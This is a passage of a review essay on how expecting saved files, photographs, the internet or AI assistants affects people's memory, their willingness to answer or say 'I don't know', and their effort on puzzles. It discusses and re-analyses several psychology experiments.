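The two groups also studied differently. In the first experiment, people who expected to have no list to consult spent about three-quarters of a second longer on each word than they had with the previous list. In the second, they spent about half a second longer. People who expected to have a list kept the same pace. In the first experiment, 82% of those who expected no list reported using a strategy, such as making up a story from the words, compared with 40% of those who expected one. In the second, the figures were 55% and 27%.

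Kelly and Risko then estimated that the change in pace could account for roughly a quarter of the drop in recall, and the use of strategies for about two-fifths. We can't add these figures together, since people who use strategies may also take longer. Neither measure is very good. Everyone had to type every word, which kept even the least interested participants on each word for a while. And Kelly and Risko asked about strategies only after the recall test, when people who had just done badly may have been more inclined to say they hadn't used one.

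So effort explains some of the poorer recall, and perhaps more than these measures capture. But recall can differ even when study time does not. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) showed every word for five seconds whatever people expected, and found a difference in recall of more than two standard deviations in each of two experiments with 40 students. If effort caused that difference, people must have differed in how hard they worked during those five seconds.

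Surprise at losing the promised help may also lower recall, as Kelly and Risko acknowledge. It can't explain why the other group slowed down while studying, since that happened before anyone lost the help, but it could explain part of the remaining difference in recall. In *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025) also describe an experiment in which people expected to see only the beginning of each item at the test. They remembered less than people who expected no help, although they didn't seem to have put less effort into studying. Something other than effort therefore seems to be involved, and surprise is one candidate.

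If people hold back effort because they see no need to remember, telling them to remember should help. It did not help in Sparrow's Experiment 2, but with about 15 students in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff found a benefit in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), where people copied a pattern and could look back at the original. When the experimenters forced people to rely on looking back as much as possible, announcing a memory test in advance largely removed the harm to memory. This suggests that people can choose to remember material even when they have an aid, but it is not evidence of an availability effect, because these participants consulted the aid throughout.

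Kelly and Risko replaced anyone who recalled less than 80% of the words while the list was on the screen, which was 13 people in the first experiment and 16 in the second. Some of them were probably not paying attention, but others may have chosen not to use the list. The large drop in recall therefore applies to people who use an aid when they have one, and may be smaller for people who tend not to.

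### Forgetting on purpose, and making room for something else

A "saved" message might work like permission to forget, as well as reducing the effort people put into remembering. In directed-forgetting experiments, psychologists tell people they can forget certain words, then test them on those words anyway. People remember fewer of these words than of the ones they were told to remember. When the instruction to forget covers a whole list, they also tend to remember the next list better.

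Directed forgetting overlaps with the effort explanation more than it competes with it. One leading account is that people stop making the effort to rehearse what they no longer need. Other accounts propose that people suppress the first list, or that the instruction makes them treat the second list as a fresh start, so that the two lists interfere with each other less. But directed forgetting also predicts that saving one thing should help people learn the next, which reduced effort alone would not predict.

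Stone and Storm's *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, a manuscript version of experiments published as Storm and Stone (2015), describes how twenty students studied a list of ten words in a file and then either saved the file or closed it without saving. They then studied a second list and took a test on it. If they had saved the first list, they could reopen it only after this test. They recalled 43% of the second list when they had saved the first and 33% when they had not, a difference of one word in ten.

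A second experiment, with 48 students, makes it unlikely that the interruption of clicking to save a file helped people keep the two lists apart. When it was time to study the first list again, the saved files opened normally for half the students and produced an error message every time for the other half. Students with working files recalled 39% of the second list after saving and 30% after not saving. Students with broken files went through the same clicks but recalled 35% either way.

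The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* attributes this to students being told that the saved file might not be accessible. In the manuscript, though, the experimenters told both groups that saving did not always work, and the groups differed in whether it actually worked. Again, people seem to have relied more on experience than on what they were told.

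In a third experiment, with 40 students, the first list had either eight words or two. Saving the eight-word list raised recall of the next list from 30% to 44%. Saving the two-word list made no difference, with recall at 48% and 49%. Two words are easy to keep in mind while learning others, so saving them frees up little memory for the next list.

The samples are small, but the benefit appeared in all three experiments and disappeared where Stone and Storm predicted it would. They did not analyse memory for the first list, so we don't know whether students who learned more of the second list had forgotten more of the first. Still, the results change how the Google effect can be interpreted. Kelly and Risko's participants had nothing else to learn, so any effort they saved on the list was wasted. When people do have something else to learn, they apparently put some of the saved effort into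 it. Whether they know less overall depends on what they do with the attention they save, which most experiments on saved and erased facts don't measure.

People also normally choose what to save. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) let participants save some of the word pairs they were learning. The participants knew they would have the saved answers on half of the test trials. They saved the hardest pairs, which they were least likely to remember anyway, so saving probably reduced their memory less than it does when an experimenter decides which items to save. Participants used the saved answers when they had them, so their improved scores reflect consultation.

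### Whether people remember the place instead

Sparrow and colleagues explain their results with transactive memory. If people treat the computer as a memory partner, they should remember what it stores and where, but forget the content itself. The folder experiment seems to show this, since participants remembered 49% of the folders and 23% of the statements.

But students had to recall the statements without a cue, whereas for the folders they were given part of the statement as a reminder. Guessing also helps with folders, because someone who remembered only the six folder names would be right about 17% of the time.

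In a second test, with 22 students, Nagam gave a reminder for both the statements and their locations. Students recalled 31% of the statements and 35% of the locations, which is not a significant difference. Guessing among the five possible locations would be right 20% of the time. The order of the questions mattered more. Students remembered only the statement in 29% of cases and only the location in 16% when asked for the statement first, compared with 11% and 33% when asked for the location first. A sample of 22 can't settle much, but a result that reverses with the order of the questions is weak support for the claim that people remember locations at the expense of content.

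People clearly remember where things are, since they can find their files. But these experiments don't establish that expecting to find something again makes people remember its location at the expense of its content.

### What people remember anyway

In earlier experiments, which their 2022 paper summarises, Kelly and Risko found that expecting to have a list impairs memory for words at its beginning more than for words at its end. People who expect the list also remember an item that stands out from the rest about as well as people who don't. Words at the beginning usually benefit from rehearsal, while an odd item gets noticed without it. This supports the effort explanation and counts somewhat against the surprise explanation, since alarm at a missing list would presumably affect memory for the odd item too.

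People who expect to have a list available may also remember its gist, or general theme. In Lu, Kelly and Risko's 2020 experiments, the words people falsely recalled fitted the list's theme, so those who expected to have their lists had evidently still picked it up. *The Gist of It* (2022), by the same researchers, compared lists from a single category with lists of unrelated words. A shared category normally makes a list easier to recall. When everyone was tested without the list, the category helped people who had expected to have the list about as much as those who hadn't.

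Magen and Tomer-Offen found the opposite. After two lists that they had been able to consult, their students typed a final list of 48 words, six from each of eight categories in random order. Those who expected to be able to consult this list too recalled words from fewer categories and fewer words within each category, and were less likely to recall related words together. The results were the same online and in the laboratory.

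The difference probably comes from the lists. People typing out 10 or 15 kinds of fruit can hardly miss the category, whereas eight categories shuffled together take some work to notice and use. Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest this explanation, although they also measured memory for categories in a different way. If they are right, gist has no special protection, and people retain whatever they pick up without trying. They might then remember the main point of a clear, well-organised article but not the structure of a complicated argument.

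The effect also depends on the kind of test. Kelly and colleagues gave people a recognition test, in which they see a word and judge whether it was on the list. In their second experiment, with 55 students, people recognised 82% of the words when they expected to have their list and 86% when they did not. This difference, about 0.3 standard deviations, is far smaller than in tests of free recall. Across their experiments, expecting to have the list mainly reduced recollection (remembering specific details of having seen the word) rather than the sense that the word was familiar.

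The cost may have been small partly because many of these participants did not plan to use their lists. In the first experiment, 72% said they had meant to rely mostly or entirely on their own memory even when they expected to have the list. Their scores fit this, as they recognised only about 85% of the words when the list was in front of them and they could have checked every one. Recognising words feels easy, so people may not think they need help. This would be consistent with a smaller availability effect in people who don't intend to consult the tool. However, some participants evidently misunderstood the question about their plans, since about three in ten said they had planned to rely at least as much on a list they knew they would not have as on their own memory.

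Magen and Tomer-Offen found a much larger drop in recognition. In their first experiment, students who expected to have the list recognised 68% of its words, against 85% for the others, and wrongly accepted 20% of new words, against 11%. The new words came from the same eight categories as the list, so a vague memory was not enough to reject them. The recall test that students had just taken could have widened the gap, because recalling a word would make it easier to recognise minutes later.

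### Photographs and screenshots

In the first study of *The cost of saving* (Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman, 2025), 38 students viewed 45 artworks on a screen. They photographed some with their own phones and some with a laboratory tablet, and only looked at the rest. Twenty minutes later, they had to pick each artwork from a set of three similar ones, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 78% of the time for artworks they had only looked at, 65% for those they had photographed with the tablet and 63% for those they had photographed with their own phones.

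In a second study, students recognised 76% of the artworks they had only looked at, 63% of those they had photographed and 54% of those they had captured in a screenshot. A third study found a similar memory impairment when students took screenshots on their own phones. The students did not look at the saved pictures again before the test, which they had not expected.

Lurie and colleagues favour the idea that capturing something makes people disengage from it, perhaps out of habit. The distraction of operating a camera doesn't explain the results, because taking a screenshot harmed memory more than photographing the screen with an unfamiliar tablet, even though another group of students ranked screenshots as easier. Time doesn't explain them either, since students spent longest on the artworks they photographed with the tablet.

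The memory impairment from taking photographs may not be the same effect as the one found with saved trivia. It was about the same size whether students used their own phones, where they would keep the photographs, or a tablet, whose photographs they had no reason to expect to see again. Lurie and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Soares and Storm in which the impairment remained even when people deleted their photographs immediately. If expecting to have the picture were the cause, the impairment should have shrunk in both cases, as the impairment from saving did when Schooler and Storm's participants had learned not to trust the computer. People might still have learned to rely on pictures through years of having them available, but the experiments do not test that. They show that the act of saving impairs memory, and someone who merely has an assistant open on the screen is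 not saving anything.

### Expecting to have a chatbot

In the closest AI version of these experiments, participants expect to have a chatbot instead of the list. *ChatGPT May Foster Human Gist Memory While Offloading Less Sufficient Information* (Vzorin, Petrova and Sedykh, 2024) reports a pilot study of 27 students who knew ChatGPT well. They read three texts, expecting to be tested without the text, with the text, or with access to ChatGPT. They actually took the test without the text, so that the researchers could measure what they had retained.

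The multiple-choice questions covered four levels of understanding, from exact wording and small details up to the main points and the overall situation the text describes. Vzorin and colleagues expected people relying on ChatGPT to spend less effort on details and more on understanding. The averages leaned this way, with students who expected ChatGPT doing best on the main points and the overall situation, and worst on wording and small details. But the effect of expectation did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.131). With 27 people and highly variable scores, the study can't distinguish a useful shift in attention from noise, or rule out that expecting ChatGPT substantially impairs memory.

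Even in a well-powered study, the effect of an assistant might differ from that of a saved file, because an assistant hasn't saved any particular fact. The message "Your entry has been saved" helps people distinguish facts they can forget from those they need to remember. An assistant gives no such signal. If Ana believes that it can answer nearly anything, she has no reason to treat the opening of the Suez Canal differently from the next fact on the page. She might put less effort into remembering all of them, or she might carry on as usual because she never decided to rely on the assistant for any specific fact. The 2011 experiments don't show which would happen, since their participants could look up the "erased" facts later and still remembered them better than the "saved" ones.

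An assistant that has Ana's document or a record of an earlier conversation is closer to a file, so the experiments with lists apply to it more directly.

Students in the list experiments could expect to see every word again without remembering any of them, but someone using an AI assistant usually has to name at least a topic. People therefore have some reason to remember that a subject exists and roughly what it involves, which could encourage the kind of gist memory that Vzorin and colleagues hoped to find. They have much less reason to remember details, because the assistant can supply those in response to even a vague question.

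It is harder to predict how much people will trust an assistant. It may give a wrong answer, or a different answer tomorrow, so it is less reliable than a file. Going by Schooler and Storm's results, people who recognise this should keep memorising. But Stone and Storm's participants saw an error message each time the file failed to open, whereas a wrong answer from an assistant can look like a right one. People who don't notice the errors will learn to trust the assistant more than they should, and may then study less. *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Store Reduces Susceptibility to External Store Manipulation*, by Pereira, Kelly and Risko, reports that people who have less confidence in a stored record are less likely to be taken in by changes someone has made to it.

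Noticing a wrong answer is more like recognition than free recall, because the person judges whether a claim they read fits what they learned. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that expecting help does little damage to this ability. Magen and Tomer-Offen's results are less reassuring. Their students accepted nearly twice as many false items when those items closely resembled the true ones, and an assistant's mistakes often closely resemble the truth. If Ana reads that the canal opened in 1859, the year its construction began, she won't be able to tell that the answer is wrong if she remembers only the century.

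## Deciding whether to answer, look it up or say "I don't know"

Suppose Ana half remembers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. She can write the date down, say she doesn't know, or look it up if she has a tool. Having a tool could change her choice even if it hasn't affected what she remembers. Experiments seem to disagree about whether it makes people more or less cautious. People give slightly fewer answers from memory when the internet is available, but they almost stop saying "I don't know" when they have an AI assistant.

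### A threshold for answering

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe the choice between answering and staying silent as a threshold. A person finds the best answer they can in memory and senses how likely it is to be right. If that probability is high enough, they give the answer, and otherwise they withhold it. How high it must be depends on what a right answer earns and what a wrong one costs. If a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one loses *l*, and withholding earns nothing, a person who wants to earn as much as possible should answer when their probability *p* of being right satisfies

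$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

This threshold is 50% when the reward and the penalty are equal, and 90% when the penalty is nine times the reward. With no penalty, any guess is worth making.

When people set a higher threshold, the answers they give are more accurate, but they also withhold some correct ones. Koriat and Goldsmith measured this trade-off in experiments published in 1994. When a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, people who could skip questions were 19 percentage points more accurate than people who had to answer everything, and gave only 3 points fewer correct answers. When a single wrong answer cost them all their winnings, accuracy rose by another 15 points, but correct answers fell by 13 points.

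Withholding answers is only worthwhile if people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If their confidence doesn't predict their accuracy, they will lose correct answers without making the remaining ones more accurate.

A tool could affect this decision by changing how confident people need to be before they answer, or how likely they think they are to be right. Either change can produce more answers or fewer, so we can't tell which has happened just by counting answers.

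### Fewer answers from memory

Ferguson, McLean and Risko tested the effect of internet access in 2015. The study had 96 participants, according to The Star's *Does access to the web affect how we evaluate our knowledge* (2015). Participants saw general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, reported whether they knew each answer, and gave it if they did. Risko explains in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* that when participants didn't know an answer, they had to look it up if they had internet access and moved on to the next question if they didn't.

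The University of Waterloo announced that people with internet access were about 5 per cent more likely to say they didn't know. They gave fewer correct answers overall, but the answers they did give were more accurate, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge*. A higher threshold for answering would have these effects. But access also changed people's feeling of knowing, which is the sense that they know an answer whether or not they can produce it. In some contexts people with access felt that they knew less, and this accounted for part of their reluctance to answer. So access may have changed both the threshold and the feeling of knowing that people compare with it. It is a little surprising that people felt they knew less, since Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) report that searching the internet makes people overrate their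 knowledge.

Participants decided whether they knew an answer before looking it up, so the study comes close to measuring an availability effect. However, participants with access had already looked up answers to earlier questions, which may have reminded them how much they didn't know. They were also shown the answer after saying "I don't know", while participants without access never found it out, so some people with access may have said "I don't know" when they meant "I'd like to check".

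Risko similarly suggested that finding out the right answer is rewarding, which could make people less keen to offer one that might be wrong. The researchers also suggested that a wrong answer may seem less acceptable when people can look up the right one. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because saying "I don't know" meant more work for people with internet access.

In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Search Engine Presence on Individuals' Metacognitive Evolutions and Remembering*, Sheikh (2024) reports the opposite result, that people were more willing to answer hard questions when they had a search engine. But Sheikh measured willingness with a questionnaire, and people who can search may say they are willing to answer because they expect to search first. The thesis therefore gives little reason to doubt the 2015 result, which is small. A direct replication would be a better test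 of it.

### Film questions and a mistaken assistant

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report a much larger effect. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The main outcome was judgment suspension, or declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". In earlier experiments, Shaw and Nave had also given people an AI that was sometimes wrong, but had not recorded whether people declined to answer.

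Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. When people rely on a good assistant, it is hard to tell whether they have stopped judging for themselves or are delegating sensibly. The researchers argue that sensible delegation can't explain reliance on an assistant that is usually wrong.

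In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, and a random half could send any question to the AI before answering. People without the AI suspended judgment on 36% of questions, and people with it on 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b, with 310 new participants, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers the model had produced earlier. People without the AI then suspended judgment on 44% of questions, and people with it on 3%.

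The other three studies added financial incentives for half the participants, who earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by suspending judgment. In Study 2 (812 people), the researchers explained this once at the start. In Study 3 (843 people), they repeated it beside every question. Study 4 (853 people) was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

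| Study | Money at stake | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so they must have given up some answers they knew or could have worked out. In Study 3, where money was at stake, people without the AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions and people with it lost about 36, judging by the averages.

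Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. People without the AI got 28% of the questions right, so on average their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with the AI got only 10% right. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why people without the AI suspended judgment less often in Study 2 than in the other studies. Study 3 left out the confidence question, and the AI had a larger effect on how often people suspended judgment.

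The advice was slightly better than Marcoccia and colleagues intended. They describe all 18 prepared answers as incorrect, but one is that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, and "green" is on their list of acceptable answers. Another is that the *Bend It Like Beckham* uniform is white with dark blue trim, and "white" is on the list. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right about 6% of the time, or 11% if the coders accepted the uniform answer. In Study 4 without stakes, people with the AI got 7% right, so they may have been doing little more than copying.

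Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people more willing to say "I don't know", and the AI to weaken this effect. In Study 2, money had no clear effect on how often people said it. In Study 3, money raised the rate by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI and the money acted largely independently, but this depends on measuring the change in percentage points. Proportionally, the rate rose by less than a third without the AI but more than quadrupled with it, from 1.7% to 7.8%.

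Having money at stake also made people with the AI more accurate. In Studies 2 and 3, they asked for advice less often when they could lose money. In Study 4, they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, but their accuracy still doubled, so they must have rejected it more often. Some may have looked the answer up elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

This possibility affects the comparison group too. The participants were working online, so most people in the "no AI" group could presumably have opened a chatbot in another tab, though they had no button for one beside the question. Like the experiments with phones in another room, these studies compare having a tool immediately available with having it slightly further away.

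### Whether the threshold moved

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. This is possible, but their confidence results suggest a simpler explanation. People who saw an answer thought they were more likely to be right, so more of their answers passed the same threshold. With equal rewards and penalties, someone who is 76% confident should answer.

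That confidence was misplaced, but participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. The model's name never appeared on the screen, and most people have presumably used better ones. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right. Trusting the assistant was a mistake in this experiment but might have been a good policy outside it, so the fact that participants used bad advice doesn't show that they were unreasonable to expect help.

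Showing that the threshold itself had moved would require evidence that people with the AI answer at a level of confidence at which people without it say "I don't know". Participants in Study 2 rated their confidence after each response, so the data might allow a rough version of this test. But they gave these ratings after deciding whether to answer, and it isn't clear what a rating of 20% means from someone who has just written "I don't know".

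Marcoccia and colleagues' measure of suspension counted blank responses and random typing as well as explicit statements of ignorance. Participants earned a base payment of 30 pence, and some may have left blanks because they didn't want to put effort into the question. The AI gave them something to copy, which would reduce blanks without changing anyone's judgment about what they know.

### How much came from merely having access

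Marcoccia and colleagues write that "merely having access" to AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment. But Studies 2 and 3 don't isolate the effect of access, because people with access usually used it. They asked for advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions without stakes and 4.93 with stakes in Study 2, and on 5.27 and 4.53 in Study 3. Study 4 doesn't isolate it either, because everyone saw an answer to every question. People suspended judgment about as often in Study 4 as in Study 3, which suggests that seeing an answer produces most of the effect, whether or not people ask for it.

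The results are therefore access effects, in which consultation dominates. They could still include an availability effect on the questions for which people did not ask for advice. The published averages limit how large it could be. If people consult the AI on a share *c* of questions, overall suspension is

$$s = c\,s_c + (1-c)\,s_u$$

where *s<sub>c</sub>* is the rate of suspension on consulted questions and *s<sub>u</sub>* the rate on unconsulted ones. The second rate is highest if people never suspended judgment after consulting the AI, in which case every "I don't know" came from an unconsulted question. So *s<sub>u</sub>* can be at most *s*/(1 − *c*).

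In Study 3 with stakes, people didn't consult the AI on 24.5% of questions, and they suspended judgment on 7.8% of all questions. Even if every suspension came on a question where they hadn't consulted the AI, they suspended judgment on at most 32% of those questions, compared with 41% in the group without AI. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups.

| Study | Money at stake | Questions left unconsulted | Suspended, all questions | Most possible on unconsulted questions | Suspended, no AI |
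|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 9% | 1.4% | 15% | 17% |
| 2 | Yes | 18% | 1.8% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 12% | 1.7% | 14% | 32% |
| 3 | Yes | 24.5% | 7.8% | 32% | 41% |

In every row, the maximum is lower than the rate without AI. This may be because people chose which questions to ask the AI about. They probably didn't ask about the ones they thought they could answer, and they would have said "I don't know" to those less often in any case. So we can't conclude from the lower rates that having the AI available made people less willing to say "I don't know" when they didn't ask it anything.

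Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, show that the choice to consult AI can depend strongly on confidence. In their first experiment, 200 people in the United States wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could press a button to see advice from ChatGPT. Before each event, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. They asked for advice on 81% of events; 126 people asked every time and 16 never did. Each standard deviation of extra confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, and each standard deviation of extra self-confidence cut them to about a fifth. How often people used AI in daily life did not predict whether they asked.

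Planning a party has no single right answer, so the figures may not carry over to film questions, though it would be surprising if confidence had no influence there. Selection could also work in the opposite direction, because people who distrust AI or have little interest in the task may neither ask for advice nor try to answer. They would have left many blanks without an AI too.

Asking for an AI's advice or declining it may make people more likely to do the same next time. Colombatto and colleagues found that people's confidence in themselves rose after the task, especially among those who had declined advice, while those who had asked for it gained more confidence in the AI. But participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In a second experiment, with 300 people, the researchers randomly assigned who received advice, and receiving it raised people's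 confidence in both the AI and themselves.

Because of selection, Marcoccia and colleagues' averages don't show even the direction of any availability effect. Study 4 lets us roughly estimate the actual rate of suspended judgment on unconsulted questions, rather than the maximum. With money at stake, people in that study suspended judgment on 7.1% of questions after seeing an answer they hadn't requested. If people in Study 3 suspended judgment at the same rate after seeing answers they had requested, those questions account for 5.4 of the 7.8 percentage points. The remaining 2.4 points would mean they suspended judgment on about 10% of unconsulted questions, although with samples of this size the true figure could easily be near zero or above 20%.

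Suppose people suspend judgment on 10% of those questions when an AI is available. If they would have done so on 5% without the AI, because they mostly knew the answers, its availability made them more cautious. If they would have done so on 40%, it made them much less cautious. The averages don't favour either possibility.

The questions on which people didn't consult the AI probably can't explain most of the drop in "I don't know" responses, unless those questions were very different from the rest. If they were typical, and people who had the AI never said "I don't know" to any of them, they would account for about 30% of the drop in Study 3 when there were stakes and about 13% when there weren't.

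The supplement to the study does not analyse consulted and unconsulted questions separately. Marcoccia and colleagues have posted their data, and since they counted requests, it should be possible to replace the maximum with the real figure. Selection would still be a problem, but a study could avoid it by including randomly placed probe questions that everyone must answer unaided.

### Two kinds of "I don't know"

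The internet and AI experiments conflict less than they seem to, because "I don't know" meant something different in each. Ferguson and colleagues' participants with internet access had to say it to look something up, while Marcoccia and colleagues' participants gave it as a final answer, after having the chance to consult the AI.

In an invented example, Ana is asked 100 questions. With no tool, she answers 60 from memory and says "I don't know" to 40. With a tool, she answers 55 from memory, looks up 43 and says "I don't know" to 2. Ferguson and colleagues would count the fall from 60 to 55 and correctly report that access made her less willing to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues would count the fall from 40 to 2 and report, also correctly, that access made her less willing to admit ignorance.

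The threshold account explains why the two changes might go together. With no tool, an answer from memory only has to be better than silence. With a tool, it also has to be better than looking the answer up. If the tool is right with probability *q* and the trouble of using it costs *k*, answering from memory beats looking it up when

$$p > q - \frac{k}{g+l}$$

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, the tool is right 95% of the time, and the effort of using it counts as losing a tenth of a point. With the tool available, Ana should answer from memory only if she is more than 90% sure, up from 50% without it. If she is 70% sure of 1869, she should write it down when she has no tool and check it when she has one. If she is only 20% sure, she should say "I don't know" without the tool and look it up with it. So a good tool should reduce how often Ana answers from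 memory and how often she ends up saying "I don't know", even if her sense of what she knows stays the same.

On this account, the decision depends on how reliable people believe the tool to be. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants behaved roughly as they should have if their assistant had usually been right, but it was usually wrong, so they lost money. The account doesn't fully explain the internet study, in which people's feeling of knowing changed as well as their threshold.

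## Effort and performance among people who decline offered AI help

People usually think about a question for a while before they answer it, look it up or give up on it, and having an assistant available may change how long they keep thinking. If Ana is stuck on a puzzle and has no tool, she can only keep thinking or give up. With an assistant open, she can also take a few seconds to request an answer that is probably right. She then loses much less by stopping, so she may stop sooner.

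### Why an offer might lower effort

Suppose a right answer is worth one point to Ana, a minute of thinking costs her *c*, and she has a chance *h* of solving the puzzle in the next minute. If stopping now is worth *V* to her, another minute of thinking pays when

$$h(1-V) > c$$

Someone who solves a puzzle herself gains only the difference between a full point and what she would get by stopping. Suppose each minute of thinking subtracts a tenth of a point. With no tool, stopping is worth nothing, so she should continue as long as her chance of solving the puzzle in the next minute is above 10%. If asking the assistant is worth 0.8 points, after allowing for its mistakes and the effort of typing, solving the puzzle herself gains her only 0.2 points more, so she should continue only if that chance is above 50%.

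Whether a person asks an AI assistant for help depends on how useful she thinks it is, and people tend to overestimate how much work an assistant saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied short tasks such as adding numbers or finding a spelling mistake. People predicted that AI would save them about 56 seconds per task. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with a chatbot, the chatbot saved 7.5 seconds on average, which could have been chance, and it made people 10 seconds slower on the easier tasks. People also overestimated the mental effort of doing the tasks alone. Both mistakes make asking for help look better than it is, so people may stop thinking sooner than is good for them.

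If people simply weigh effort against benefit, most of the lost effort should occur just before a consultation, and researchers who study decliners should find little or none. People who stop early because they can ask the assistant will mostly go on to ask it, so researchers will count them as users. The decliners will mostly be people who solved the puzzle before asking seemed worthwhile, or who expect so little from the assistant that *V* is close to zero for them, and neither group has much reason to reduce their effort.

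Decliners might still make less effort for other reasons. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that working alone feels harder once people are used to AI finishing tasks in seconds. People who feel this way might settle for a guess without asking the AI. But an offer could also make decliners work harder. They may go over their reasoning more carefully if they want to be surer of an answer they could have checked, and some may want to prove that they don't need help.

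### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants had a chatbot beside each puzzle and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

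In Study 1, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71% right when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about four times in five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of the work but keep judging the result.

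Shaw and Nave write that the chatbot's presence "displaced internal reasoning". However, their averages mostly reflect the effect of consulting it, so the relevant results here are those for the puzzles people didn't ask it about.

We can estimate from the published figures how well people did on puzzles where they didn't consult the chatbot. When the chatbot was set to be right, people consulted it on 54% of puzzles and followed it 93% of the time, which accounts for about 50 percentage points of their 71% accuracy. The other 21 points must come from the 46% of puzzles on which they asked nothing, so they got about 45% of those right, almost exactly the score of the people who had no chatbot. The same calculation for puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong gives at least 44%.

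In Studies 2 and 3, everyone could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one randomly placed probe, which they had to solve alone. Study 2 had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave classified 170 people as "Independents" because they used the chatbot once or never.

With no time limit, Independents got 51.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was available, while the whole group got 46.9% right on the probe. With the time limit, the figures were 34.0% and 32.6%. In Shaw and Nave's statistical model, without the limit, the Independents' odds of a right answer were 1.30 times the odds on the probe (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.03). With the limit, they were 0.92 times the odds on the probe (0.59 to 1.42). Neither ratio differs significantly from 1 (equal odds). The second is below 1 even though the Independents' raw score was slightly higher,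 presumably because the model adjusts for differences between people and puzzles.

Study 3 had a similar result. Half of its 450 participants earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. On the probe, independents got 64.6% right with payment and feedback and 44.7% without, close to the 64.2% and 42.4% for all participants.

The Independents were not a random sample, though. Compared with people who used the chatbot more, they trusted AI less and enjoyed effortful thinking more, although the two groups did equally well on a short intelligence test. Some Independents had also asked the chatbot about one puzzle. A better test would compare each Independent's answer to the probe with their own answers when the chatbot was available.

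The probe also allows a comparison that doesn't depend on who declined. People in Study 2 who had no time limit did about as well on the probe (46.9%) as people in Study 1 who never had a chatbot (45.8%). In Study 3, people without the money and feedback scored slightly lower (42.4%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Having the chatbot for other puzzles therefore doesn't seem to have made people much worse at solving one alone. But Study 1 took place in a laboratory and Study 3 online, so the samples may differ in other ways. The chatbot was also off during the probe, so any effect would have to come from having had it earlier.

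These results concern accuracy, and Shaw and Nave provide much less evidence about effort. In Study 3, people rated their confidence after each answer, averaging 82% when the chatbot was available and 78% on the probe. But the 82% includes both puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and those on which they didn't. Shaw and Nave mention response times in their analysis plan, but they report no results for them in the main text.

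### Fractions after the assistant has gone

Liu and colleagues measured giving up more directly. In their second experiment, 585 people solved three easy fraction problems, then eleven problems of increasing difficulty, and finally three more without help. During the middle eleven, 308 people had an AI assistant in a sidebar, while the other 277 had a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, which everyone had already seen. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on right answers.

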